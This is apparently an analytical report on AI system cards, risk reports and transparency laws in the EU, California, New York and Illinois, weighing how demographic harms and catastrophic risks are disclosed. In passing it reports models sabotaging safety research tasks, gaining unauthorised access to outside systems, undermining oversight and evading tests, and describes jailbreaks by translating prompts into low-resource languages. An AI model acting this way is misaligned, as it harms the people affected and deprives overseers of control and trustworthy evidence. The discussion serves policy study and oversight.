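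A similar disagreement concerns Anthropic's Claude 4 card. The Future of Life Institute rated its coverage of biology and chemistry as highly detailed, with more than ten tests and comparisons with both people and other models. Reed and colleagues found that no test in the same card met more than 11 of their 23 criteria, even counting criteria met only partly. The institute was comparing companies, and Anthropic reported many tests. Reed and colleagues checked whether a reader could interpret each test, which can be hard even when a company reports many. Their finding is more useful for checking Anthropic's conclusion, while the institute's is more useful for learning which companies are testing at all.

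*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the Norwegian research institute Simula, concludes that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest results. Some depend on Anthropic's private testing software, others on large computing budgets or on settings that the public version does not offer. Simula also compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and found similar practices at those two companies.

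The reviewers' most serious criticism is that Anthropic disclosed three safety regressions in the card but did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Protection against prompt injection and the handling of self-harm had also become worse. The sevenfold increase is hard to judge without the underlying rates. Any such increase would be a reason to qualify a headline about safety, but a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would be much less alarming than one from 10% to 70%.

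The reviewers also write that Anthropic stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions used to test it. They still credit Anthropic with disclosing more about contamination than OpenAI and Google do. A ranking of the three companies on this subject would therefore put Anthropic first without showing that it discloses less than it used to.

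Whether training data counts as disclosed depends just as much on the standard used. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, lists Fable 5's training data as undisclosed. Anthropic's cards have a section on training data, so a reviewer who only checked for the topic would mark it as present. A reader who wanted to know which books, websites or languages the model had learned from would agree with DeepLearning.AI that the data is undisclosed.

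### Three reasons for an omission

A result may be missing because the developer never ran the test, withheld the result, or published it elsewhere. *AI Transparency Atlas* labels anything its search does not find "absent", so it cannot distinguish an untested model from one with unpublished results. The distinction matters because an untested risk needs a test, a withheld result may need an independent reviewer, and a result published elsewhere needs only a link.

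When a card omits information, the easiest explanation to confirm is that the laboratory published it elsewhere, as Google DeepMind does in its separate safety reports. In its September card, Anthropic refers readers to its August risk report for more on its judgement of alignment risk. Its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), also describes the models' intended users more clearly than the card does. It presents them as models for very difficult technical work and explains which organisations can apply for the less restricted version.

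Outside testers sometimes publish important details after the card comes out. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) appeared on December 2, fifteen days after the model's release. SecureBio had access from October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13. It tested whether the model would refuse requests related to evading biosecurity screening. An early version with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

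SecureBio's account shows that outside testing changed the product, which a table of final scores could not show. It also shows how much the model's safety had depended on a single layer of protection a few weeks before release. The documents from launch day did not include SecureBio's own account.

Withholding is harder to confirm, because readers usually learn of it only if the developer or an outside tester mentions it. Anthropic calls its training mix "proprietary" and published its August risk report in redacted form, so readers at least know that something is missing from both. Some secrecy is justified, since a full set of questions about making a pathogen could help an attacker. The share of training text in each language could not, though it might help a competitor. Developers could state in the card whether they are withholding information to protect the public or their business.

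Developers occasionally admit that they have not tested something. OpenAI warns that its jailbreak results measure the model without the extra safeguards in its products, so they cover only one layer of protection. Anthropic's manipulation test used simulated people, which leaves open how persuasive Mythos 5.1 would be with real ones. These admissions help readers by identifying exactly what is unknown. A developer may also decide that a model does not need a report. In 2025, OpenAI declined to publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". This reason does not show which tests OpenAI had run.

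The missing bias results in the Astra card are harder to interpret, because OpenAI does not explain why it stopped reporting the comparison of answers for male and female names after GPT-5.6. Cost is an unlikely reason, since another model grades the answers. OpenAI may have stopped running the test, or run it and left out the result.

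## What do newer templates and laws require?

Newer templates and laws fill many of the 2019 template's gaps on severe risks, but they do much less about unequal performance. Developers of the most advanced models now have to disclose how they assess severe risks, mainly to regulators in the European Union and mainly to the public in California. Neither the EU nor California requires them to publish a general-purpose model's results by demographic group.

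### Three newer templates

Mitchell and colleagues designed a card for a trained model, and researchers have since proposed cards for other things. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format for describing how auditors did their work. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Hazard-Aware System Card, which tracks a product's hazards and fixes from version to version. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) documents individual tests and the scores people report from them.

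| | Audit Cards | Hazard-Aware System Card | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit described | An audit | A product over time | A test and its results |
| Main fields | Auditors, scope, method, access and resources, integrity, review | System blueprint, hazard log, guardrails, flaws fixed in this version | Design, preparation, execution, upkeep, reporting |
| Tried on | 20 evaluation reports and 21 governance frameworks | An invented health chatbot | About 102,000 published results |
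| Use so far | Proposal | Proposal | Public website |

An audit card lists who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and time they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. The average score was 0.86. Scope averaged 1.25 and method 1.15, but access and resources averaged only 0.35, and integrity, which covers the choice and payment of auditors, averaged 0.15. None of the reports specified what change to the model, such as further training, would make the results out of date.

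These scores measure only disclosure, so a report could admit that nobody had reviewed the audit, explain why, and still get full marks for that item. Practice has also improved in places since the survey. For example, OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra card how long Apollo Research had to test the model and what access it had.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat borrow their idea from computer security, where each publicly known flaw gets its own number. Each safety hazard would get a similar number, such as ASH-2025-0023, and each version of the card would list the hazards the developers had fixed. In their invented example, people get dangerous advice from a health chatbot by framing questions around celebrity wellness trends. The chatbot's developer numbers the hazard, strengthens a filter, changes the chatbot's instructions and publishes version 1.3 of the card.

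Such numbers could link a model's card to incidents discovered later, such as the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police. They could also be used for demographic harms, since the hazard log covers severe bias as well as unsafe content. OpenAI could assign a number to the racial gap in its child-safety classifier and record in each later version whether the gap had closed. But without a central registry, each company would assign its own numbers, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues acknowledge could cause overlaps and confusion. Each company could also decide for itself what counts as a hazard.

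The Evaluation Cards website collects scores from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers. For each score, it shows whether anyone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result and whether the score is comparable with others. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on answer length. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of those their scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold.

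Some of these figures may overstate the problem. The site uses structured records, so a setting that a company reported only in a long system card may count as missing. The 5% threshold also ignores chance variation. Even so, disagreement in half the cases is a good reason to distrust comparisons between a company's own score and a rival's published one.

Evaluation Cards is the only one of the three in public operation, and its developers are working to integrate it with Hugging Face. They write that most earlier reporting formats remain proposals, and that filling in another form duplicates work. Audit Cards and the Hazard-Aware System Card also appear to be proposals still. Staufer and colleagues suggest that developers could add the missing audit details to existing system cards, which would probably be easier than persuading laboratories to publish a separate document.

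### The EU's two documents

The EU's AI Act requires documentation from companies that offer general-purpose AI models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to show they comply. Under the code, companies write two documents for different readers.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* is the closer of the two to a 2019 model card. It has fields for the model's name, versions, architecture, licence, intended uses, training process, training data, computing power and energy use. The form marks who can see each field. Companies that build products on the model receive their fields without asking, while the AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, has to request its fields. National authorities get theirs through the AI Office. Some fields also give some readers more detail than others. For example,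 the AI Office can learn the model's exact size, while the others see only a range. The public has no right to any of this information, though the Commission's *Transparency Chapter* encourages model developers to consider publishing some or all of it.

One field covers the subject, geography and language of the training data. This is close to what Mitchell and colleagues asked for, and more than OpenAI or Anthropic gave in their September cards. But the form has no field for test results. In its one field on bias, the company describes the methods it used, "if any", to address biases in the training data. A company could truthfully answer that it used none, and the companies that build on its model would not see the answer.

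Companies that build on a model can ask for further information if its developer has signed the Code. The developer agrees to provide whatever they need to understand the model's abilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. A firm that makes hospital software could request error rates by language or dialect, but the developer may never have measured them.

The second document, the Safety and Security Model Report, covers severe risks and applies only to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the developer to explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for leaving out this kind of information when it judged the biological risk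 from Mythos 5.2.

The developer also reports all relevant test results, how it elicited the model's abilities, how the scores compare with human scores, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It compares the model's risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. The Model Report requires details that Reed and colleagues found in none of the company reports they checked, such as sample questions and a full account of elicitation.

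The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on sale, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The company must update the report when the reasoning in it no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so readers of a published system card cannot tell how much more the office knows.

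### Where the Code puts discrimination

The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- people losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Discrimination is not one of the four risks, although the entry on manipulation mentions exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics. Non-discrimination is among the examples that developers must draw on when they list other possible risks, and "discriminatory bias" is on a list of model tendencies that could be a source of systemic risk.

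Suppose a developer finds that its model gives worse medical advice in Maltese than in English. It would put discrimination on its initial list of risks, then check whether the risk has three essential characteristics: it must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Because weaker models also serve Maltese speakers badly, the developer could plausibly conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced abilities and stop assessing it. The Model Report would show the AI Office how the developer had sorted the risks, but would not necessarily include any results for Maltese.

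Critics had objected to this filter while the Code was still a draft. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that restricting the Code to risks from high-impact capabilities excluded discrimination and other harms that the AI Act recognises. In a joint letter, which the Center also published, civil society groups complained that fundamental rights appeared only "on an informational basis". *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the European commissioner Henna Virkkunen, argued that once a model counts as posing systemic risk, its risks to fundamental rights need no further test of severity.

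The final version is somewhat stronger than that draft because developers must now consider non-discrimination when they compile their list. But the filter remains, and the experts who led the drafting want the Commission to state clearly that the duties cover only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

Incident reports can also disclose demographic harm. If a model's involvement leads to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, the developer must report it within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement. The report would come after people had been harmed, whereas Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to find such problems before release.

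The AI Act covers performance by group more directly in its separate rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to customers to include, where appropriate, how well the system performs for the specific groups it is meant for. This is close to the 2019 template's disaggregated results, but it applies to a finished product with a defined purpose. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model has to measure the differences in performance between groups itself or get them from the model's developer.

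### Enforcement and hidden choices

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Enforcement for older models begins in 2027, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

Martino Lena argues that these powers will not be enough, because a safety claim depends on judgement calls that developers present as technical steps. One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to count Astra's refusals as successes in capability tests, which depends on whether it is worse to overestimate a dangerous ability or to miss one. She also cites OpenAI's decision to release Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and Anthropic's decision not to give Britain's AI Security Institute access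 to Mythos 5.1 before release.

The decision to stop testing is another such choice. One developer might stop after three days and another after three months, and both might report finding no serious failures. A regulator would need to know why each thought it had done enough. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make these choices. Developers would state what they decided at each point and why, but the AI Office would not tell them what to decide. It could then compare developers and question the outliers.

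The Code already covers part of this. Signatories describe in the Model Report how they decided to go ahead, and they keep records of "key decisions" about systemic risk, which the AI Office can request. But each company chooses which decisions count as key. A common list would standardize that choice, though companies might learn to give stock answers.

### California's transparency report

California's law, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, those whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold. Before or at release, the developer must publish a transparency report on its website with:

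- its web address and a way to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces
- intended uses and general restrictions on use

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under their safety framework. A system card or model card that contains all this information counts as the report. The same developers must also publish their safety framework and comply with it.

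The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
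- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Discrimination is not on this list, however many people it affects. If a medical chatbot gave worse advice to one group and dozens of people died over a year, the deaths would not meet the definition either, because they would not come from a single incident. The list of supported languages is the part of the transparency report closest to the original purpose of model cards, but a developer can list Hausa without disclosing how well the model works in it. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not about fairness. A job applicant rejected by an employer's AI tool because of race would have to rely on California's employment discrimination law.

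The table shows where demographic harm fits in each document.

| Document | Readers | Place for demographic harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU Model Documentation Form | Regulators on request; business customers in part | One field, on bias in training data |
| EU Model Report | AI Office; the public may get a summary | Developers consider it, but analyse it fully only if they judge it systemic |
| EU instructions for high-risk systems | Customers who use the system | Performance for specific groups, where appropriate |
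| California transparency report | The public | None, apart from a list of languages |

SB 53 helps with some other omissions in system cards. If a developer redacts a document it publishes to comply with the law, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. Readers can then tell whether the developer is protecting the public or its trade secrets. This requirement doesn't help with tests that the developer never ran or never mentioned.

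The law also covers models that companies use only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. A company could also start using a new model internally and release it between two summaries, since OpenAI and Anthropic each replaced their leading September models within eleven weeks.

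Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers only deaths and injuries from loss of control or stolen models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Claude Opus 4.7's attacks on a real company's website, which Anthropic disclosed in October, would probably not qualify. Under the EU's Code, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

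### SB 53's first year

California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the results of their assessments, so Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) is too harsh in concluding that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions". But nobody has to check those results. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required audits.

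*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led by Scott Singer, takes a more favourable view of SB 53, presenting it as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. The report notes that some once-hypothetical risks have been documented in the year since the law passed, with models exploiting previously unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases.

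The Carnegie report finds that much is still missing and recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Officials also have to decide which companies the law covers, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and which incident reports to handle first.

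The Carnegie report is a guide to implementing SB 53 and does not measure whether the law has made anyone safer. There is still little public evidence on that question, since the state's first summary of incident reports isn't due until January 2027. Two people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which the law regulates, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

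### New York, Illinois and audits

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers beginning in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

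*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the main argument for going beyond disclosure. Many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, so even a longer card would not let the public check them. Independent auditors could examine these details in private and publish their conclusions. The audits would cover the whole company, including how it uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions.

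Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the next level, auditors get more confidential information and look at more of the company. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more auditing. Still, the levels are useful for judging the Illinois audits, whose value will depend on how much the auditors can see.

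### The case against heavier duties

Industry groups have opposed even the lighter version of these duties. An analysis for the California State Assembly recorded that TechNet and others opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, though some might not have had time to respond to the latest changes to the bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* discusses the cost of complying with differing state laws, which a single federal law could replace. It also finds that these laws share many duties, including publishing a safety framework and assessing risks, so companies can reuse much of the work. Companies can meet every deadline for reporting incidents by following the shortest, but they would still have to track which events count as incidents under each law.

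Detailed requirements can also go out of date quickly. For example, a law prescribing the two biology tests OpenAI may soon retire would have kept companies running them. The Carnegie report acknowledges this problem but notes that waiting is risky too. The EU's Code partly avoids the problem by requiring "state-of-the-art" tests without naming any, but this gives companies more room to choose tests that suit them.

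The rules could also cover too many companies. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warn that, on some estimates, hundreds of models will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years. A full Model Report on a model well behind the leaders would be expensive and probably reveal little, so they want the Commission to update the threshold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter far more demanding than current industry practice, but notes that its benefits depend on wide adoption. Because the Code is voluntary, heavier duties could discourage companies from signing.

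Longer reports also take time from the people who do the testing. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that filling in an audit card would burden small organisations and evaluators who have little time, such as those who get a few days with a model before release. Regulators have limited time too. The experts behind the EU's chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, because it would otherwise lack the staff to scrutinise what companies send it.

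## Should demographic harms and catastrophic risks share one document?

Developers should report demographic harms and catastrophic risks in separate documents, but put the main findings on both in one short summary. A report on severe risks needs long arguments, some secrecy and its own update schedule, and readers would struggle to find results by language or group inside it. The shared summary is needed because some harms belong to both subjects. If a model refuses dangerous requests in English but answers them in Hausa, Hausa speakers get less protection and attackers everywhere get a way around the safeguards. Someone who read only one of the separate reports could miss one of these effects.

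### The case for one document

A company makes one decision to release a model, so anyone judging that decision needs to see all the harms together. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic concluded that its work to date passes a "societal cost-benefit test". It based this on its finding that four catastrophic risks were low: sabotage by AI models, automated research, weapons made with known chemical and biological agents, and weapons made with new ones. The benefits it considered were broader and included informing the world about AI. Anthropic added that other risks matter and that its usage policy and other research address them. Unequal service to different groups probably would not have changed the conclusion, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic counted it.

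One document also gives outsiders a single place to look for missing results. When OpenAI stopped comparing answers for male and female names, readers could tell because the test disappeared from its cards. If OpenAI had published its fairness results in occasional papers, nobody would have known when to expect the next one. Having one document didn't stop OpenAI from dropping the test, but a card with fixed headings would at least have forced the company to write "not tested" under one of them.

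Advocates of sociotechnical evaluation, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, offer another argument for covering demographic harms and catastrophic risks together. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposed three layers of testing. Capability evaluation tests the system in isolation, human interaction evaluation examines what happens when people use it, and systemic impact evaluation examines its effects on society, the economy and the environment. The paper argued that context determines whether a capability causes harm, and that most safety testing covers only capability. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which draws on this framework, describes capability tests as early indicators that are not enough to establish real-world harm.

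All three layers of Weidinger and colleagues' framework apply to both catastrophic risks and demographic harms. For biological weapons, a developer could test a model's knowledge, then study whether novices with the model do better in a laboratory, then check whether companies that sell DNA would notice a suspicious order. For unequal medical advice, it could measure errors by language, then study whether patients follow the bad advice, then examine what happens when a whole region's clinics rely on the model. It would therefore be wrong to separate the two subjects on the grounds that the first is technical and the second social. But the framework is a way of testing, and a developer could apply it equally well in two reports.

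### Safeguards that fail more often in some languages

The best reason to connect the subjects is that safeguards against severe misuse can themselves work unequally. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review from August, describes attacks that got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating harmful prompts into low-resource languages, which have little training text, compared with under 15% for high-resource languages. *Minionese* (2026), a newer set of multilingual safety tests, cites a 2024 finding that models produced unsafe answers about three times as often in low-resource languages. Developers have since replaced those models, so the figures are a poor guide to current rates.

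*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (June 2026) found that models still refused fewer harmful requests in languages with less training data, while answering harmless ones. The study tested both types of request in 23 languages and measured refusals separately for each type. Otherwise, a low refusal rate might only mean that the language confused the model and it followed all instructions badly.

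The August review also describes IndicJR, a 2026 test by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri in 12 Indic languages, which found that safety consistently got worse as the available training data decreased. It also found that models refused more often when prompts required the answer in a fixed data format, but these extra refusals did not prevent jailbreaks. A card that reported only the number of refusals would have made the safeguards look better than they were.

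Researchers disagree about the cause. Earlier work suggested that models are worse at recognizing harm in low-resource languages, but the June study found that the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The AUC (the chance that a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one) was above 0.85 in most languages, where guessing would give 0.5. This distinction was weaker in low-resource languages.

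A model could recognise harm and still fail to refuse. Suppose it refuses any request whose internal harm score is above 0.5. In English, harmful requests score 0.9 and harmless ones 0.1. In another language, harmful requests score 0.4 and harmless ones 0.05. The model ranks the requests correctly in both languages but refuses nothing in the second. If this is the main cause of the gap in refusals between languages, a developer may be able to fix it by adjusting how the model responds to the score, without first improving its knowledge of the language.

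Refusal rates also miss some failures. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues that existing tests measure safety only by whether a model refuses, so they overlook cases in which it goes along with a user's dangerous assumption. For example, a model might refuse to name a lethal dose but accept a user's false belief that a certain dose is safe.

Neglecting a language can affect people who don't speak it. *Minionese* cites 2025 research in which further training on harmless text in a low-resource language broke a model's safeguards. Another 2025 study found that such damage spreads between languages through only about 20% of a model's weights.

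The rates may overstate how much an attacker gains from these gaps. According to the August review, models also follow instructions less reliably in low-resource languages, so an attacker who gets past the safeguards may receive worse help. To judge the risk, a reader would need to know how often the safeguards fail and how capable the model is in each language.

Other safeguards also fail more often for some groups than for others. Perspective API disproportionately flagged comments in African-American English, and OpenAI's child-safety classifier misses more abuse in images tagged as Black. These demographic results measure how well the safeguards work, so moving them to a separate fairness report would leave the safety report incomplete.

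### The case for separate documents

A hospital choosing a medical chatbot needs error rates by language and age, while a biosecurity specialist needs to know how testers tried to get dangerous information out of the model. The hospital could easily miss the short section on bias in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6. A separate report on bias would be easier to find, and readers would see immediately how little it contained.

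Demographic harms and catastrophic risks also need different standards of evidence. A developer can measure unequal performance by running the same tasks for each group and counting the errors, and a customer can often repeat the test. Nobody can measure the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened, so the developer has to argue from partial evidence. If both subjects follow the same standard, readers may demand impossible precision about catastrophes or, worse, accept a reassuring argument about fairness when the developer could have supplied numbers.

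Secrecy is a more moderate reason for separate documents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason hardly applies to a model's error rate in Hausa, so a developer shouldn't delay publishing that rate while lawyers and security staff review everything else. But the developer could also redact parts of a single document, so secrecy alone does not require two.

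A better reason for separate documents is that the two kinds of information need updating at different times. Results by language change with each new model, so they belong with its release, but risks from a company's internal use of AI can change between releases. METR argues in its June 2026 progress report that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for judging misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at its public release.

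Some evidence also emerges long after release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system. Anthropic found the incident in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and described it in September. The company's February risk report focused on Opus 4.6 but could not have included the incident, because nobody had discovered it yet.

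### Anthropic's system cards and risk reports

Anthropic already separates its release documents from its assessments of severe risk. In October 2025 it published Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the first of these assessments, which it described as practice for possible duties under its own safety framework. Two reviews accompanied the pilot, one by other Anthropic staff and one by METR. In February 2026, Anthropic followed up a commitment in the Opus 4.6 system card by publishing a sabotage report on that model alone. That month it also published a broader *Risk Report*, the first in a series it expects to publish every three to six months.

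Anthropic says the new reports go beyond its system cards by examining its safeguards as well as its models, covering models that it uses only internally, and giving an overall judgement of each risk. For each catastrophic risk, Anthropic also estimates how much its own systems add to the danger from other companies' AI, and how high the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. These estimates can differ because a company could add little to the total risk while following practices that would be dangerous if everyone adopted them.

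The August report had 186 pages, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. It covered Anthropic's models as of July 15, including the unreleased Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, so a system card for a released model would have been an odd place to assess it.

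The August report also revealed a failure that no test of a model could have found. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The February report, published during that period, had listed the classifiers among Anthropic's protections. The Next Web considered this the most serious disclosure in the report, but most news coverage led with the new misalignment rating. Important findings can therefore be overlooked in a long document even when it covers only severe risks.

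Anthropic publishes risk reports on catastrophic risks, but it has no separate, regular report on how well its models perform for different groups of users. Its system cards still contain a bias test and some results by language. A company that moved those results out of its cards would need to commit to publishing them somewhere else.

### What a risk report can argue

A table of results shows what happened in a set of tests. In a risk report, a developer draws on those results, and on facts about its safeguards and how people use the model, to argue for a conclusion about harm. The report resembles a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators in some hazardous industries, such as nuclear power, prepare safety cases.

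In its February report, Anthropic wrote that sabotage would be very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything they did. It wrote that serious sabotage would be highly plausible if models routinely carried out important technical work with very little oversight, with the likelihood depending on the models' goals and how well people monitored them. The same coding test score can therefore support different conclusions about risk, because it would not show which of these situations a company was in.

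In the August report, Anthropic makes its case about misalignment in eight numbered claims. They broadly cover how likely a harmful tendency is to exist, how much damage it could do and how likely safeguards are to fail to stop it. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without getting caught. Several other claims depend on this one, because a lack of observed misbehaviour is reassuring only if testers would probably have noticed it.

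A short calculation shows how much depends on that claim. Let *p* be the chance, before testing, that a model has a severe hidden flaw, and *d* the chance that the tests would reveal such a flaw. If the tests find nothing and never raise false alarms, the remaining chance of a flaw is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Suppose that, before testing, there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain flaw. If the tests would catch the flaw 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to 1.1%. If they would catch it only 30% of the time, the chance falls to 7.2%. A table would show zero failures in both cases, so the developer has to argue separately for its estimate of how often the tests would catch the flaw.

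Writing the argument out also lets critics find its weak points. Anthropic claims that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". It gives four lines of evidence, two of which it says make such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Together, these can support the stronger claim if they are independent. But if the models could hide their behaviour well, both Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones would be less convincing.

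### METR's reviews

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

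This makes the "low" verdict less likely to last. Good monitoring could continue to protect people as models improve, but limited capability stops protecting them once a model is capable enough. The review appeared 97 days after the July cut-off, when Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1. A reader who saw only the word "low" would not know that the reason for it might soon no longer apply.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples in that version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The veto is still a weakness, since the public might never learn of a review that a company blocked.

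Other METR reviews also questioned Anthropic's evidence. In March, METR (2026) disagreed with the Opus 4.6 sabotage report mainly over evaluation awareness, which may have made the alignment tests less reliable. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found that the February report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how people used the model and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the most important fields.

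METR saw extensive private data before publishing its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In three reviews, METR accepted the company's overall judgement of risk but not all of the case for it. METR could make these criticisms because Anthropic had written down its reasoning. A separate risk report gives such reasoning enough space, though only a reviewer with access to private evidence can check much of it.

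### Three designs compared

The table compares three ways to organise the information. In the last, the developer writes a short summary that covers both subjects and links to specialised reports.

| Criterion | One full document | Separate documents | Shared summary with linked reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a result | Hard in a very long document | Easy for readers who know which report to open | Easy if the links are clear |
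| Harms that interact | The facts are there, but may be far apart | The facts may be in different reports | The summary can put them together |
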